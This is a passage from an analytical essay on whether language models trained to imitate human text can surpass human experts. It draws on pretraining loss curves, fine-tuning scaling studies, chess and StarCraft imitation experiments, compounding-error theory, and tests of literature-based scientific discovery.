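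The timing of the fall in loss matters most for judging the claimed slowdown. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi reads the chart as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years apart, except for GPT-4.5. Loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3 and has fallen a long way since. If GPT-5.5 was the first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5, the gain at GPT-5.3 presumably came from further training of an older one. According to The Free Press Journal, OpenAI agrees in a footnote that the curve steepened sharply in 2026, and credits this mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, with some help from AI.

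On this evidence, the slowdown that Silver and Sutton saw in April 2025 was real. The pretraining behind OpenAI's main products had made little progress for two years. But Silver and Sutton appear to have been wrong to treat the pause as a sign that the method was near its limit, since the loss fell once OpenAI invested in pretraining again.

There are reasons to be cautious about the chart. OpenAI changed how its software splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so losses per token before and after the change are not comparable without a correction. Thezvi reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who writes about AI progress, suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Thezvi also reports that OpenAI admits the test set is small. No other company has published such figures. The chart covers code, so it is not direct evidence about science.

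Changes in the newer models' training data could also lower their loss on code without any advance in learning from *human* text. Pretraining data now commonly includes text that models generated or rewrote, and a developer may add more code. To test the slowdown claim as Silver and Sutton stated it, OpenAI would have to train models on human text alone and publish the same curve.

### Why a rising capability index cannot settle the matter

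People who doubt that AI is slowing often cite the Epoch Capabilities Index. It combines scores from many benchmarks using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together. A model that does well on hard benchmarks gets a high rating even if it was never tested on easy ones. Epoch AI found in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the top rating rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before.

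This is good evidence that AI progress as a whole has not slowed. But the index rates finished products, so it cannot show which stage of training caused the improvement, and it could have accelerated even if pretraining had stagnated completely. The faster growth began within months of the first reasoning models, which suggests that much of it came from reinforcement learning. It also coincided with the years in which OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed.

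Mythos shows that the cause of a model's gains is hard to identify even when one company owns all the data. Anthropic computed its own version of the index and found that Mythos broke above the previous trend for its models. It attributes the gains it can identify to human research, without giving details. thezvi's *Claude Mythos #3* attributes most of the jump to the renewed ability to train larger models. The post also describes an analysis by the technology writer Ramez Naam, who found no acceleration when he compared Mythos with other companies' models. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt challenged that analysis. None of them could tell from the index alone how much of the gain came from pretraining and how much from later stages.

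### How accuracy grows with the number of examples

Supervised fine-tuning is the other form of imitation, and its returns are easier to measure because the experiments are cheap. An early measurement comes from *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), which fine-tuned models on varying numbers of school mathematics problems with human-written solutions. Accuracy rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of examples, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. If a doubling adds three points, gaining three points might take a thousand new examples at first and half a million later.

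They also found that better base models gained less each time the dataset grew. This supports Silver and Sutton's view that data has to be judged by whether it improves a strong learner. But Yuan and colleagues got more from the same problems by having models write many solutions to each one and training on those that reached the right answer. A model with 7 billion parameters scored 49.3 per cent this way, compared with 35.9 per cent when it trained only on the human solutions.

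Later work replaced short human solutions with long reasoning written by stronger "teacher" models. For *OpenThoughts* (2025), Guha, Marten and colleagues ran more than a thousand experiments to find the best way to build such a dataset. Accuracy kept rising as the dataset grew to its final size of 1.2 million examples, and a 7-billion-parameter model trained on all of them scored 53 per cent on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition. Asking the teacher for 16 different answers to each question was an effective way to enlarge the dataset, so the gains did not require 1.2 million new questions. The strongest model was not the best teacher. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), from the chip maker Nvidia, also reports gains from adding questions and from adding answers per question, with new questions helping more.

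A very small, carefully chosen training set can do nearly as well as a much larger one. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) selected 1,000 questions from a pool of 59,000 for difficulty, variety and quality, and fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on reasoning that one of Google's models had written. The fine-tuned model solved half the problems from the 2024 AIME. Training on the whole pool raised the score to 53 per cent, or one more problem out of 30. Training on 1,000 questions chosen at random gave 37 per cent.

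The base model probably already had most of the ability from pretraining, and the thousand examples taught it to reason at length before answering. This is a more likely explanation for the plateau than a lack of useful fine-tuning data beyond those examples. The two results also came from models of very different sizes, and a smaller model may need far more examples to learn to reason this way. In either case, a flat fine-tuning curve does not measure how much more a model could learn from human text during pretraining.

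*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) shows that imitation can look more successful than it is. The researchers fine-tuned open models of up to 13 billion parameters on answers from ChatGPT, and human raters judged the resulting models competitive with ChatGPT. More careful tests showed that the models had copied its confident style but gained little accuracy, except on tasks that the copied answers covered well. Using a better base model helped far more than adding examples.

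OpenThoughts and s1 do not refute this. Their examples include the working as well as the answer and concentrate on the kinds of problem in the tests, and they started from base models with much more mathematical knowledge. Their success is also weak evidence for learning from *people*, because the reasoning in their examples came from models that had been trained with reinforcement learning. Nobody has published a set of long human solutions on a similar scale, so the curve for human-written reasoning is unknown.

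### Whether fine-tuning only memorises

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (SFT is supervised fine-tuning and RL reinforcement learning), Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) argued that what a model learns from examples does not carry over to new situations. If it did, a flat curve would matter less. One of their tasks was a card game in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In another task, the model navigated city streets, and the available moves changed from compass directions to left and right.

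Fine-tuning improved performance under the old rules but worsened it under the new ones. In the text version of the navigation task, fine-tuning reduced the share of correct steps under the new rules from 80.8 per cent to 1.3 per cent, while reinforcement learning raised it to 91.8 per cent. This suggests that the fine-tuned model kept giving compass directions regardless of the instructions.

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) traces much of this failure to the training examples. When every example carries the same instructions, a model can ignore them and still answer correctly. When the researchers varied the instructions during training, fine-tuned models followed new rules well and stayed as accurate on the old ones. Adding worked reasoning to the examples helped the models with harder versions of the tasks, such as making the target number from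 five cards instead of four. These results show that the original experiment tested a narrow form of fine-tuning, and that part of the apparent limit came from how its examples were written. The researchers tested only the card game and a box-pushing puzzle, so fine-tuning may not generalise as well as reinforcement learning on other tasks.

### Buying examples from experts

When the web has no good examples of a skill, a developer can pay someone to write them. This has become a large business. In June 2025, Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, which built its business on organising such work. Its competitors include Surge AI, Turing and Mercor. TechCrunch's *Mercor quintuples valuation to $10B with $350M Series C* (2025) reported that Mercor was paying its contractors more than $1.5 million a day, at an average of about $85 an hour.

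At that price, developers can afford expert writing for fine-tuning but not for pretraining. If experts wrote a steady 40 words a minute, a billion tokens would cost around $28 million. Experts write proofs more slowly than that, so a billion tokens of proofs would cost more.

Developers have also changed what they buy from experts. At first, experts mostly wrote example answers for fine-tuning or compared answers that a model had written. Increasingly, developers ask for tasks with graders, such as a broken program with hidden tests or a simulated office application with a rule for deciding whether the job is done. The model makes its own attempts instead of learning from an expert's example, and the grader determines which attempts are rewarded in training. TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley bets big on 'environments' to train AI agents* (2025) cited a report that Anthropic's leaders had discussed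 spending over $1 billion on such environments within a year. One supplier, Mechanize, was offering engineers salaries of $500,000 to build them.

Money spent on graders no longer buys data to imitate, although people still do the work. The shift to graders, like GPT-5's smaller training run, suggests that written answers had become a worse investment than the alternative. It doesn't show what another billion dollars' worth of written answers would have achieved.

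A task is useful for this kind of training only if the model sometimes fails it, and such tasks have become harder to write. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough idea of the difficulty. Its organisers offered $500,000 in prizes for expert questions with short, checkable answers, and tested each question on the leading models before accepting it. Of more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 produced questions that the models failed, and these went on to human reviewers. The tests used models from 2024, and today's models are much stronger.

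The scarcity varies by field, though, and problems that models fail are still easy to find in bioinformatics. Andrew Ho left OpenAI after eight months to sell training data, and The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data* reports his view that existing datasets barely cover most economically valuable skills. One of his first products is a set of complex bioinformatics analyses. He says that even GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, succeeds on them only about 30 per cent of the time.

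The difficulty there is in grading. Ho writes that even with a record of an expert doing a job well, it is "challenging to understand whether alternate, counterfactual paths produce good or bad outcomes". He expects AI companies to spend more than $100 billion on targeted data in the coming years. At the 2025 rate, $100 billion would cover about 180 years of Mercor's payments to contractors. He has an obvious interest in that forecast, but his point about grading does not depend on it. If a developer can't score the alternatives to an expert's solution, it can train only on that solution, and copying it remains the practical method, whatever its returns.

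## Testing whether an imitator can outperform the people it imitates

The argument for a ceiling is that imitation trains a model to choose each possible move, word or answer as often as people do. If people choose the right answer to a problem 40 per cent of the time, a perfect imitator does too. More text or a larger model would only make the model copy people more closely, including their mistakes.

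Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Transcendence* that a model trained to imitate several experts can't have a higher expected score than the best of them. The proof assumes that the experts answer the same questions, that each answer in the training data comes from an expert picked at random, and that the data is unlimited. The model then learns the average of the experts' probabilities, so its expected score is the average of theirs, which can't exceed the highest.

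The proof assumes that the model draws its answers at random with the probabilities it learned and that every expert is equally likely to answer every question, but both assumptions often fail in practice.

### Always choosing the commonest answer

In a chess position with four possible moves, experts might choose the right one 40 per cent of the time and each of the three wrong ones 20 per cent of the time. An imitator that copies these frequencies is also right 40 per cent of the time. If it instead always plays the experts' most common move, it is right every time in this position and outperforms them.

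The right move needs only more support than any single wrong move, not a majority. The percentages could also describe one player who errs at random, and Zhang and colleagues proved that an imitator can beat such a player too.

Now suppose the experts tend to make the same mistake. They choose the wrong move 50 per cent of the time, the right move 30 per cent, and the other two moves 10 per cent each. An imitator that always plays the experts' most common move would then always be wrong.

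Developers control this choice with a setting called temperature. In its usual form, the software raises each probability to the power 1/temperature and rescales the results to add up to one. At a temperature of 1 the model uses the probabilities it learned, and near 0 it nearly always picks the likeliest answer. The table shows how often the imitator is right in the two examples:

| Temperature | Scattered mistakes (per cent right) | Shared mistake (per cent right) |
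|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 57 | 25 |
| 0.25 | 84 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 99.7 | 0.6 |

So whether an imitator can beat its sources depends less on how many mistakes they make than on whether they make the same ones.

### Chess players below a rating cap

Zhang and colleagues tested this on games from Lichess, a free chess site. They trained small models, with 50 million parameters, to predict the next character in the written record of a game. They trained each model only on games by players rated below a cap of 1000, 1300 or 1500, and did not give it the rules, the players' ratings or a view of the board. They then rated each model from 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, at three levels of strength.

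At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both played at a level of about 1500, well above anyone in their training data. They exceeded their caps only at low temperatures. The model capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap at any temperature.

Lowering the temperature helped mainly by removing blunders at critical moments. For the model capped at 1000, it raised Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning by an average of only 2.15 percentage points per move, but by much more in a few positions. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6 to 29.6 per cent.

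To explain the failure at 1500, Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like one rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that the same isn't true of players rated 1500 and 2000. The errors that better players still make would then come from things none of them understands. In positions that came up often enough to compare, players in the higher-rated datasets chose more similar moves. That fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, because good players also agree when they are all right. The model may also have reached its own limits, since it was small and had to work out the position from the list of moves. Training a larger model on the same games would be a useful check.

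The experiment shows that an imitator can outperform its sources, but it tested this at a modest level of chess. Silver and Sutton's claim concerns the best experts, whose mistakes may well be the kind that voting can't remove. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their result gives no evidence of a model finding solutions that a human expert could not.

They also tested language models of up to 7 billion parameters on questions about Wikipedia passages, and lower temperatures improved the answers. But this test did not compare the models with the people who wrote their training text, so it shows only that reducing randomness helps outside chess.

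### Learning from specialists

People write most about what they know, which violates the proof's other assumption. If a lawyer and a cryptographer each answer 90 per cent of questions correctly in their own field and 30 per cent in the other's, each scores 60 per cent on a test divided equally between the two fields. If each wrote 80 per cent of the text in their own field, an imitator at temperature 1 would score 78 per cent in both (0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 30), beating both of its sources without any voting. If the proportions were reversed, so that each field's text came mostly from the outsider, it would score 42 per cent.

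In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this mechanism "skill selection" and call the removal of scattered errors "skill denoising". In a third mechanism, "skill generalisation", a model combines what different people know to answer a question that none of them could. They tested all three on a network of facts about invented people and places, so that nothing a model had learned in pretraining could help.

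The denoising experiment used up to 100 artificial experts, each with random false beliefs about the facts it did not know. When 100 experts were right about only 20 per cent of the facts, a model trained on their writing answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly. The experts' false beliefs were spread across many answers, so the true answer was usually the most common. At temperature 1, the model was about as accurate as a single expert.

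In the test of selection, each expert knew as little as 1 per cent of the facts but wrote more often about familiar topics. With enough experts, the model came close to perfect accuracy, and it did better the more closely the experts kept to those topics.

Generalisation was much harder. One expert might know where a person was born, and another what language people speak there. Abreu and colleagues trained a model with a billion parameters on the separate facts, along with 80,000 examples that each combined two facts known to the same expert. They then tested it on questions that required combining facts no single expert knew. The model had learned nearly every separate fact, but it answered 34 per cent of these questions correctly, compared with 20 per cent for simple guessing strategies. Rephrasing the separate facts in many ways during training raised this to 37 per cent. Accuracy rose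 to over 60 per cent when the model wrote down the intermediate fact before answering, but that mostly turns the problem back into selection, because at least one expert knew each step.

These experiments show that the mechanisms work when researchers build the right properties into the data. They do not measure how often mathematicians' or programmers' errors are independent, or how reliably scientists keep to their own subjects. But selection is easy to recognise in real models, as in Chinchilla's exam results across 57 subjects.

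### Which standard these gains meet

In *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, the economist Cunningham (2023) distinguishes two ways a model could be "superhuman". It could make smaller errors across a whole set of questions than any one person does, or it could beat the best person on each question. He argues that averaging and specialisation can easily achieve the first, but that the second requires the model to combine people's knowledge, make better assumptions than they do, or use knowledge they have but can't express.

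Selection can give a model a wider range of knowledge than any person has, but in number theory it can at most make the model as good as the number theorists it imitates. The model can outperform them at number theory only if they make different mistakes or if it combines their knowledge in ways they have not.

In 2023 Cunningham knew of no clear example of a question that a language model could answer but no person could. His nearest example was GPT-3's skill in Catalan, which made up a tiny part of its training text. He inferred that GPT-3 could answer questions in Catalan that no Catalan speaker could. To do so, it would combine its skill in Catalan with knowledge that speakers of other languages already have.

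He also noticed that many benchmarks could not reveal superhuman performance. If people write the answer key and a model gives a better answer than theirs, the benchmark marks it wrong. A fair test needs a standard that does not depend on human opinion, such as the result of a game.

### How small errors build up

Imitators can also do worse than the people they imitate, especially on long tasks. Suppose a model copies an expert's next step correctly 99.9 per cent of the time in situations the expert would have reached. A mistake may put the model in a situation the expert never reached, where it has no example to copy and may keep making mistakes.

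In the worst case, every step after the first mistake is wasted. The model then wastes an average of about 5 steps in a 100-step task and about 368 in a 1,000-step task, so a task ten times longer wastes about 75 times as many steps. If the model could recover from each mistake immediately, it would waste an average of only 0.1 steps in the shorter task and 1 step in the longer one.

Ross and Bagnell proved a general version of this in 2010. If the imitator errs at a rate ε per step on the expert's own path and the task has H steps, the expected loss can grow in proportion to ε × H², and they found simple cases where it does. A common remedy, which is still a form of imitation, is to let the learner act and then ask the expert what to do in the situations its mistakes have created. If one mistake does only limited damage, the loss then grows with H instead of H². For language models, this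 would mean having experts continue the model's flawed drafts instead of writing more finished work, which seldom shows how to recover from a mistake.

The squared bound is too pessimistic for many modern systems, according to *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024). "Behaviour cloning" is training on recorded examples alone. The analysis covers models trained with the logarithmic loss, which language models use, and assumes that the model is flexible enough to represent the expert. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, and a model that uses the same parameters at every step, the paper proved that the model's loss in performance relative to the expert grows only in proportion to H. If the whole task earns a single score between 0 and 1, as when a finished proof is either right or wrong, the guarantee does not get worse as the task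 gets longer.

That guarantee depends on how hard the expert's behaviour is to learn, and it may be harder to learn for long proofs than for short ones. People are also inconsistent. Foster and colleagues proved that when the expert is inconsistent, the squared growth is unavoidable in some tasks where every step earns a score. The growth is only proportional if mistakes are recoverable in a suitable sense.

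They tested the theory by training models to imitate expert programs that controlled a simulated walking robot and played an Atari game. After they put the scores on a common scale, the gap between model and expert stayed the same or shrank slightly as the task got longer. Length also made little difference in a simplified test with generated text, though those results were less clear.

Compounding errors can therefore make imitators fail at long tasks, but they don't always. The theory concerns how closely a model can match an expert, so even the favourable results don't explain how a model could outperform the expert.

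### Imitation and trial and error in Go and StarCraft

In games, researchers can train the same kind of program either by imitation or by self-play and measure the results against people. The first AlphaGo used both methods. It learned to predict the moves in about 100,000 games by strong amateurs, according to Quanta Magazine (2017), and then improved by playing against itself. The second stage trained the program to win games rather than to predict moves accurately (Silver, 2016).

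AlphaGo Zero, the successor to AlphaGo, learned only from games against itself, starting with random moves. DeepMind (2017) reports that AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated a world champion. The losing version had learned by trial and error as well as from human games, and the two programs differed in design, so the result is weaker evidence against imitation than it is often taken to be.

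A less famous experiment makes a fairer comparison, because researchers trained a network with the same design as AlphaGo Zero's to imitate human games. The imitator played better at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it after about a day of training. AlphaGo Zero won more even though it was still worse at predicting professionals' moves. Both programs searched through possible continuations before choosing a move, so the imitator was not relying on imitation alone.

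For StarCraft II, a war game played in real time, there are ratings for each stage. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, trained a program called AlphaStar, first by imitation and then by trial and error against versions of itself. They entered it anonymously on the game's official online ladder, where it played each of the game's three factions:

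| Faction | After imitation only | After trial and error |
|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 3,607 | 6,275 |
| Terran | 3,947 | 6,048 |
| Zerg | 3,544 | 5,835 |

The imitator's average rating of 3,699 put it above 84 per cent of human players. But it had learned from 971,000 recordings of players rated above 3,500, and then trained further on 16,000 wins by players rated above 6,200. Its rating was close to that of the weakest players it had imitated, and about 2,500 points below the 6,200 cutoff for the second group.

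The simple ceiling argument implies a result nearer the average of the sources. Compounding errors would explain the shortfall well, since a game of StarCraft involves thousands of actions, but the experiment does not isolate their effect. AlphaStar's reaction delays and the limit on how fast it could act might also have hurt an imitator of fast human players.

Trial and error added more than 2,300 points on average, but AlphaStar still wasn't superhuman. Scientific American reported that it ranked in the top 0.15 per cent of about 90,000 players on the European servers, or roughly the top 135.

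Another of AlphaStar's results is awkward for anyone who would do without human data. In a smaller test on a single map, Vinyals and colleagues rated several versions on a scale where a program that does nothing scores 0:

| Training | Rating |
|---|---|
| Trial and error with no human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Trial and error starting from the imitator | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for straying from the imitator's behaviour | 1,400 |
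| The same, with rewards for following strategies from human games | 1,540 |

The program that learned without human data did worse than the weakest opponent built into the game, which scored 418. Each step offers about 10^26 possible choices, so random play is very unlikely to produce something like a fleet of aircraft and the skill to use it. The full system was strongest when human examples influenced its training throughout. The test had a fixed computing budget, so more computation might have helped the version without human data.

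Human examples gave only a temporary head start in Go, but in StarCraft trial and error needed them to work at this scale. Imitation alone finished well behind in both games. The programs could also play millions of games with a clear winner, which is much harder to arrange in most human work.

### Whether predicting text is harder than writing it

Another objection to the ceiling is that predicting human text may take more intelligence than its writers have. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, raises this possibility by asking the reader to imagine predicting the next word of every text on the internet.

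One of his examples is a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the two primes. Suppose a line begins with 2,021,027. Whoever wrote it first chose 1,009 and 2,003, then multiplied them, which takes a minute with pencil and paper. A model that reads the line from left to right sees the product first and has to find its factors. With primes hundreds of digits long, the multiplication is still easy for a computer, but no known method could find the factors on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time.

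The example shows a gap in the ceiling argument that doesn't involve temperature or crowds. A perfect imitator of this list would produce the same lines as the people who wrote it, in the same proportions. But if someone gave it a new product, it would complete the line with the correct factors. The people who wrote the list could not do this, and they never had to, because they chose the factors first and then multiplied them.

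Mathematics and science contain many texts of this kind. A teacher can choose the solution of an equation and then build the equation around it. A chemist writes down the yield of a reaction after measuring it, while a model has to predict the yield from the description of the method. The authors of such texts had information that the reader lacks, so perfect prediction would require working it out. (Whether models have learned facts from text that no person has noticed is the subject of the next section.)

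The argument seems right that the training objective has no ceiling at human ability, but it doesn't show that training will bring a model close to the perfect score. Training encourages an ability only to the extent that it lowers the average loss. Suppose one token in a billion is a three-digit number that a model could predict only by factoring. Going from a blind guess among a thousand numbers to certainty would lower the loss on that token by 6.9, but the average loss by only 0.000000007. The scaling laws in earlier sections involve differences of 0.01. Such a rare and difficult ability would have almost no effect on training, and a model that never learned it could still have a nearly perfect average loss.

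Some text also can't be predicted by any feasible method. If a list gives large numbers followed by their prime factors, the digits of those factors are effectively random to a model that cannot factor the numbers, as is an author's arbitrary choice of a character's name. More training on the same list would not necessarily help.

Yudkowsky goes further and argues that predicting text is harder than being a human, so it would be surprising if models trained to do it ended up thinking as people do. Critics have answered that this compares the difficulty of a task with the ability of a learner, and a difficult task does not make the learner good at it. The world's demands on people also have no upper limit, and people meet them only in part. One could also accept everything Yudkowsky says about the training task and still hold that current models mostly imitate, because imitation is the part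 of the task they have learned.

Another doubt is how much information text contains. Yudkowsky says a model has to reconstruct the thoughts behind an author's words. Blake, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, replied that language is too imprecise, and writers are too often mistaken, for a model to recover enough to make valid predictions about highly abstract subjects. This is plausible for a single passage, but less convincing for a subject that thousands of people have described independently, because their mistakes partly cancel out, as they did among the weaker chess players. This averaging isn't possible for a result that only one laboratory has measured.

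A model that has a superhuman ability may not use it when answering questions. Cunningham points out that an imitator asked where Venus will be on a given date should give the answer a person would give. When asked to continue an astronomer's record of where Venus was on that date, it should give its best prediction of the observation. If the model could predict Venus's position more accurately than people can, only the second prompt would show it. A test that only asks models questions could therefore miss abilities they learned through prediction.

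## Testing whether human text holds knowledge that no human has

Silver and Sutton claim that existing human data cannot yield new theorems and breakthroughs. But a conclusion that nobody knows may follow from what people have already written. For example, a chemist and a doctor might each publish half of an argument, in journals with no readers in common. Nobody would know the conclusion, although anyone who read both papers could draw it. However, reading cannot reveal the outcome of a future experiment if no recorded observation bears on it. The claim therefore depends on how much undiscovered knowledge the literature implies, and on whether a model trained to imitate that literature can find it.

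### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, called such conclusions "undiscovered public knowledge". In 1986 he connected about 2,000 articles on Raynaud's syndrome, in which blood vessels in the fingers and toes close up in the cold, with about 1,000 articles on dietary fish oil. The two groups of researchers took almost no notice of each other. The Raynaud's researchers had linked the syndrome to thick blood, clumping platelets and over-reactive vessels, and the fish oil researchers had found that fish oil lessened all three. Swanson proposed that fish oil might help Raynaud's patients, which nobody had suggested before.

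Researchers at Albany Medical College then tested fish oil on 32 patients with Raynaud's. They concluded in 1988 that it may improve tolerance to cold and delay the spasms. Their full report a year later found the benefit only in patients whose Raynaud's was not caused by another disease. The literature had implied a promising hypothesis, but it took a trial to find out which patients the treatment helped.

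Computers can retrace Swanson's steps. *Toward discovery support systems* (Gordon and Lindsay, 1996) replicated his discovery and developed search methods to support others like it. *A graph-based recovery and decomposition of Swanson's hypothesis using semantic predications* (Cameron, Bodenreider and colleagues, 2013) recovered it semi-automatically from statements that software had extracted from medical papers. But both teams knew which connection they were looking for. The hard part is telling which few connections deserve a trial, because ten thousand medical topics make 50 million pairs, and a great many of those pairs share some intermediate topic.

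### Ranking materials before anyone studied them

Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues (2019) tested a ranking of this kind in *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature*. They gave every word in 3.3 million abstracts an embedding, which is a list of 200 numbers. Training adjusts the numbers so that each word's list helps to predict the words around it. As a result, words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar lists. The program received no information about chemistry other than the abstracts.

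The researchers then ranked materials by how close their embeddings were to the embedding of "thermoelectric", which describes a material that turns a difference in temperature into electricity. Some of the highest-ranked materials had never appeared in the same abstract as that word. They ranked highly because they had appeared with related words, such as those for certain crystal structures or electrical properties.

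To test whether the ranking could predict discoveries, the team rebuilt it for many past years, each time using only abstracts published before that year. On average, a material in the top 50 was eight times as likely to be studied as a thermoelectric within the next five years as a randomly chosen unstudied material. A compound of copper, gallium and tellurium was in the top five of the ranking built from abstracts published before 2009. Researchers first reported it as a thermoelectric in 2012, and it proved to be one of the best thermoelectrics known.

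A weakness of this test is that it counts what people went on to study. Materials scientists also look for candidates that resemble known ones, so the ranking may partly have predicted their habits. In *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*, Sourati and Evans (2023) improved the prediction of future discoveries by up to 400 per cent by adding information about which scientists work on which topics. Such a large gain suggests that the method predicts what scientists will study as well as how materials behave.

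As a second check that does not depend on anyone's habits, Tshitoyan and colleagues used quantum physics to calculate how much power the materials should deliver. The average for their top ten new candidates was 2.4 times the average for known thermoelectrics. This result was calculated rather than measured, but it suggests that the abstracts did hold information about untested materials.

### Choosing the real result of an experiment

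Language models can use far more of a text than which words appear together. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) describes BrainBench, a test built from abstracts published in 2023. Each item pairs a real abstract with a copy that has altered results but the same background and methods. A model's choice is the version to which it assigns the lower perplexity. The models averaged 81 per cent correct and 171 human experts averaged 63 per cent, where guessing gives 50. Even the experts who rated their knowledge of an item's topic highest scored 66 per cent.

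The models may have scored well because they had already seen the answers. The researchers looked for signs of this by comparing each abstract's perplexity with how far ordinary compression software could shrink it. A text that a model has memorised, such as the Gettysburg Address, is much more predictable to the model than its compressibility would suggest. The BrainBench abstracts did not show this pattern. Three of the researchers later provided stronger evidence against leakage in *Matching domain experts by training from scratch on domain knowledge* (2024). They trained a tiny model, with 124 million parameters, on neuroscience papers from 2002 to 2022, and it did about as well on BrainBench as the experts. Leakage is a much less likely explanation for this result because the researchers chose all the training text themselves.

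It is less clear what the models were predicting. Journals prefer certain kinds of result, and a model that has learned what neuroscientists tend to publish could recognise a real abstract without knowing much about brains. Editing the abstracts may also have left stylistic clues. The models did much worse when they saw only the sentences containing the results, so they must have used the background and methods, but they could still have been judging which result was more publishable. Recognising a result is also easier than proposing the experiment. Still, BrainBench comes closer than the chess experiments to showing that a model can outperform specialists in their own subject, and its answers came from laboratory results rather than expert opinion.

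### Inferring a fact that no document states

In both of these tests, the clues were ordinary prose that might have hinted at the answer. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) removed that possibility by inventing the clues. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on documents that each gave a single distance between a known city and Paris, which was identified only as "City 50337" and not described in any other way. When the researchers then asked which city it was, or what people eat there, the models could often answer correctly without writing down any intermediate steps.

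In similar tasks, a model trained on individual input-output pairs could write out the function that connected them, and one trained on individual coin tosses could tell whether the coin was biased. Since the models had the evidence only in their parameters, they must have combined it during training. This matters for the supply claim too, because it means a model can extract something from a collection of documents that none of them contains.

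The ability was unreliable, especially in the smaller model and for complicated structures. Some of the same researchers ran a related experiment in *The Reversal Curse* (2023). Berglund, Tong and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name celebrities' parents, and it was right 79 per cent of the time. When they gave it the parent's name and asked for the child, it was right 33 per cent of the time. Each answer implies the other, so a model can't always state a fact that its training text implies. Abreu and colleagues' weak results on combining two experts' facts fit the same pattern.

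### Models that have read nothing recent

All of these discoveries were modest, and in the last test the researchers knew the answer before they started. A cleaner and more ambitious test is to train a model only on text from before a certain date and ask it for something that people discovered later. Developers built several suitable models in 2025 and 2026, including TypewriterLM and talkie. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained talkie on 260 billion tokens from before 1931.

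Luo and colleagues tested several of these models on two sets of school science questions, ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge. Most questions have four options, so guessing gets about 25 per cent right. The last two rows show modern models for comparison.

| Model | Latest training text | Parameters | Easy questions (per cent) | Hard questions (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.2 billion | 30.3 | 22.0 |
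| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 0.3 billion | 33.9 | 22.9 |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7 | 23.9 |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3 | 27.9 |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8 | 35.6 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 billion | 50.8 | 28.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4 | 51.6 |

Some of the questions require modern knowledge, which puts the older models at a disadvantage. Even so, a model that scores no better than guessing on hard school science will not discover relativity, and its failure would not be evidence about the limits of imitation.

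Their main handicap is a lack of text. By the Chinchilla formula, limited text adds about 0.26 to the loss of a model trained on 260 billion tokens, four times as much as it adds for Qwen3, which was trained on 36 trillion. The old text also contains transcription errors, because software had to read it from scanned pages. Levine and colleagues found that, with the same amount of computation, a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions reached only 30 per cent of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70 per cent. The researchers estimate that they can collect more than a trillion tokens and build a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT.

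So far, the best evidence that models can go beyond their training text comes from a programming test. Levine and colleagues showed models trained on pre-1931 text a few short programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asked for new ones. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of 100 attempts worked. The models solved a few problems, always with a single simple line or a small change to an example. In one case, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues take this as a sign that the model understands inverse functions. That may be right, but with 100 attempts, a one-character change could also be luck. Performance improved slowly with model size, and all the models remained far behind those trained on the web.

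Neither they nor Luo and colleagues report a scientific discovery. The nearest attempt is a version of Michael Hla's GPT-1900, trained by reinforcement learning on experiments that nineteenth-century physics could not explain, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model has to work out why the old theory fails. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* reports that it scores 0.58 on Hla's own physics test. This falls short of independent discovery, because the prompt supplies the crucial observation and states that there is a problem to solve. It is also a poor test of imitation, because the model was trained by reinforcement learning.

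### How later knowledge leaks in

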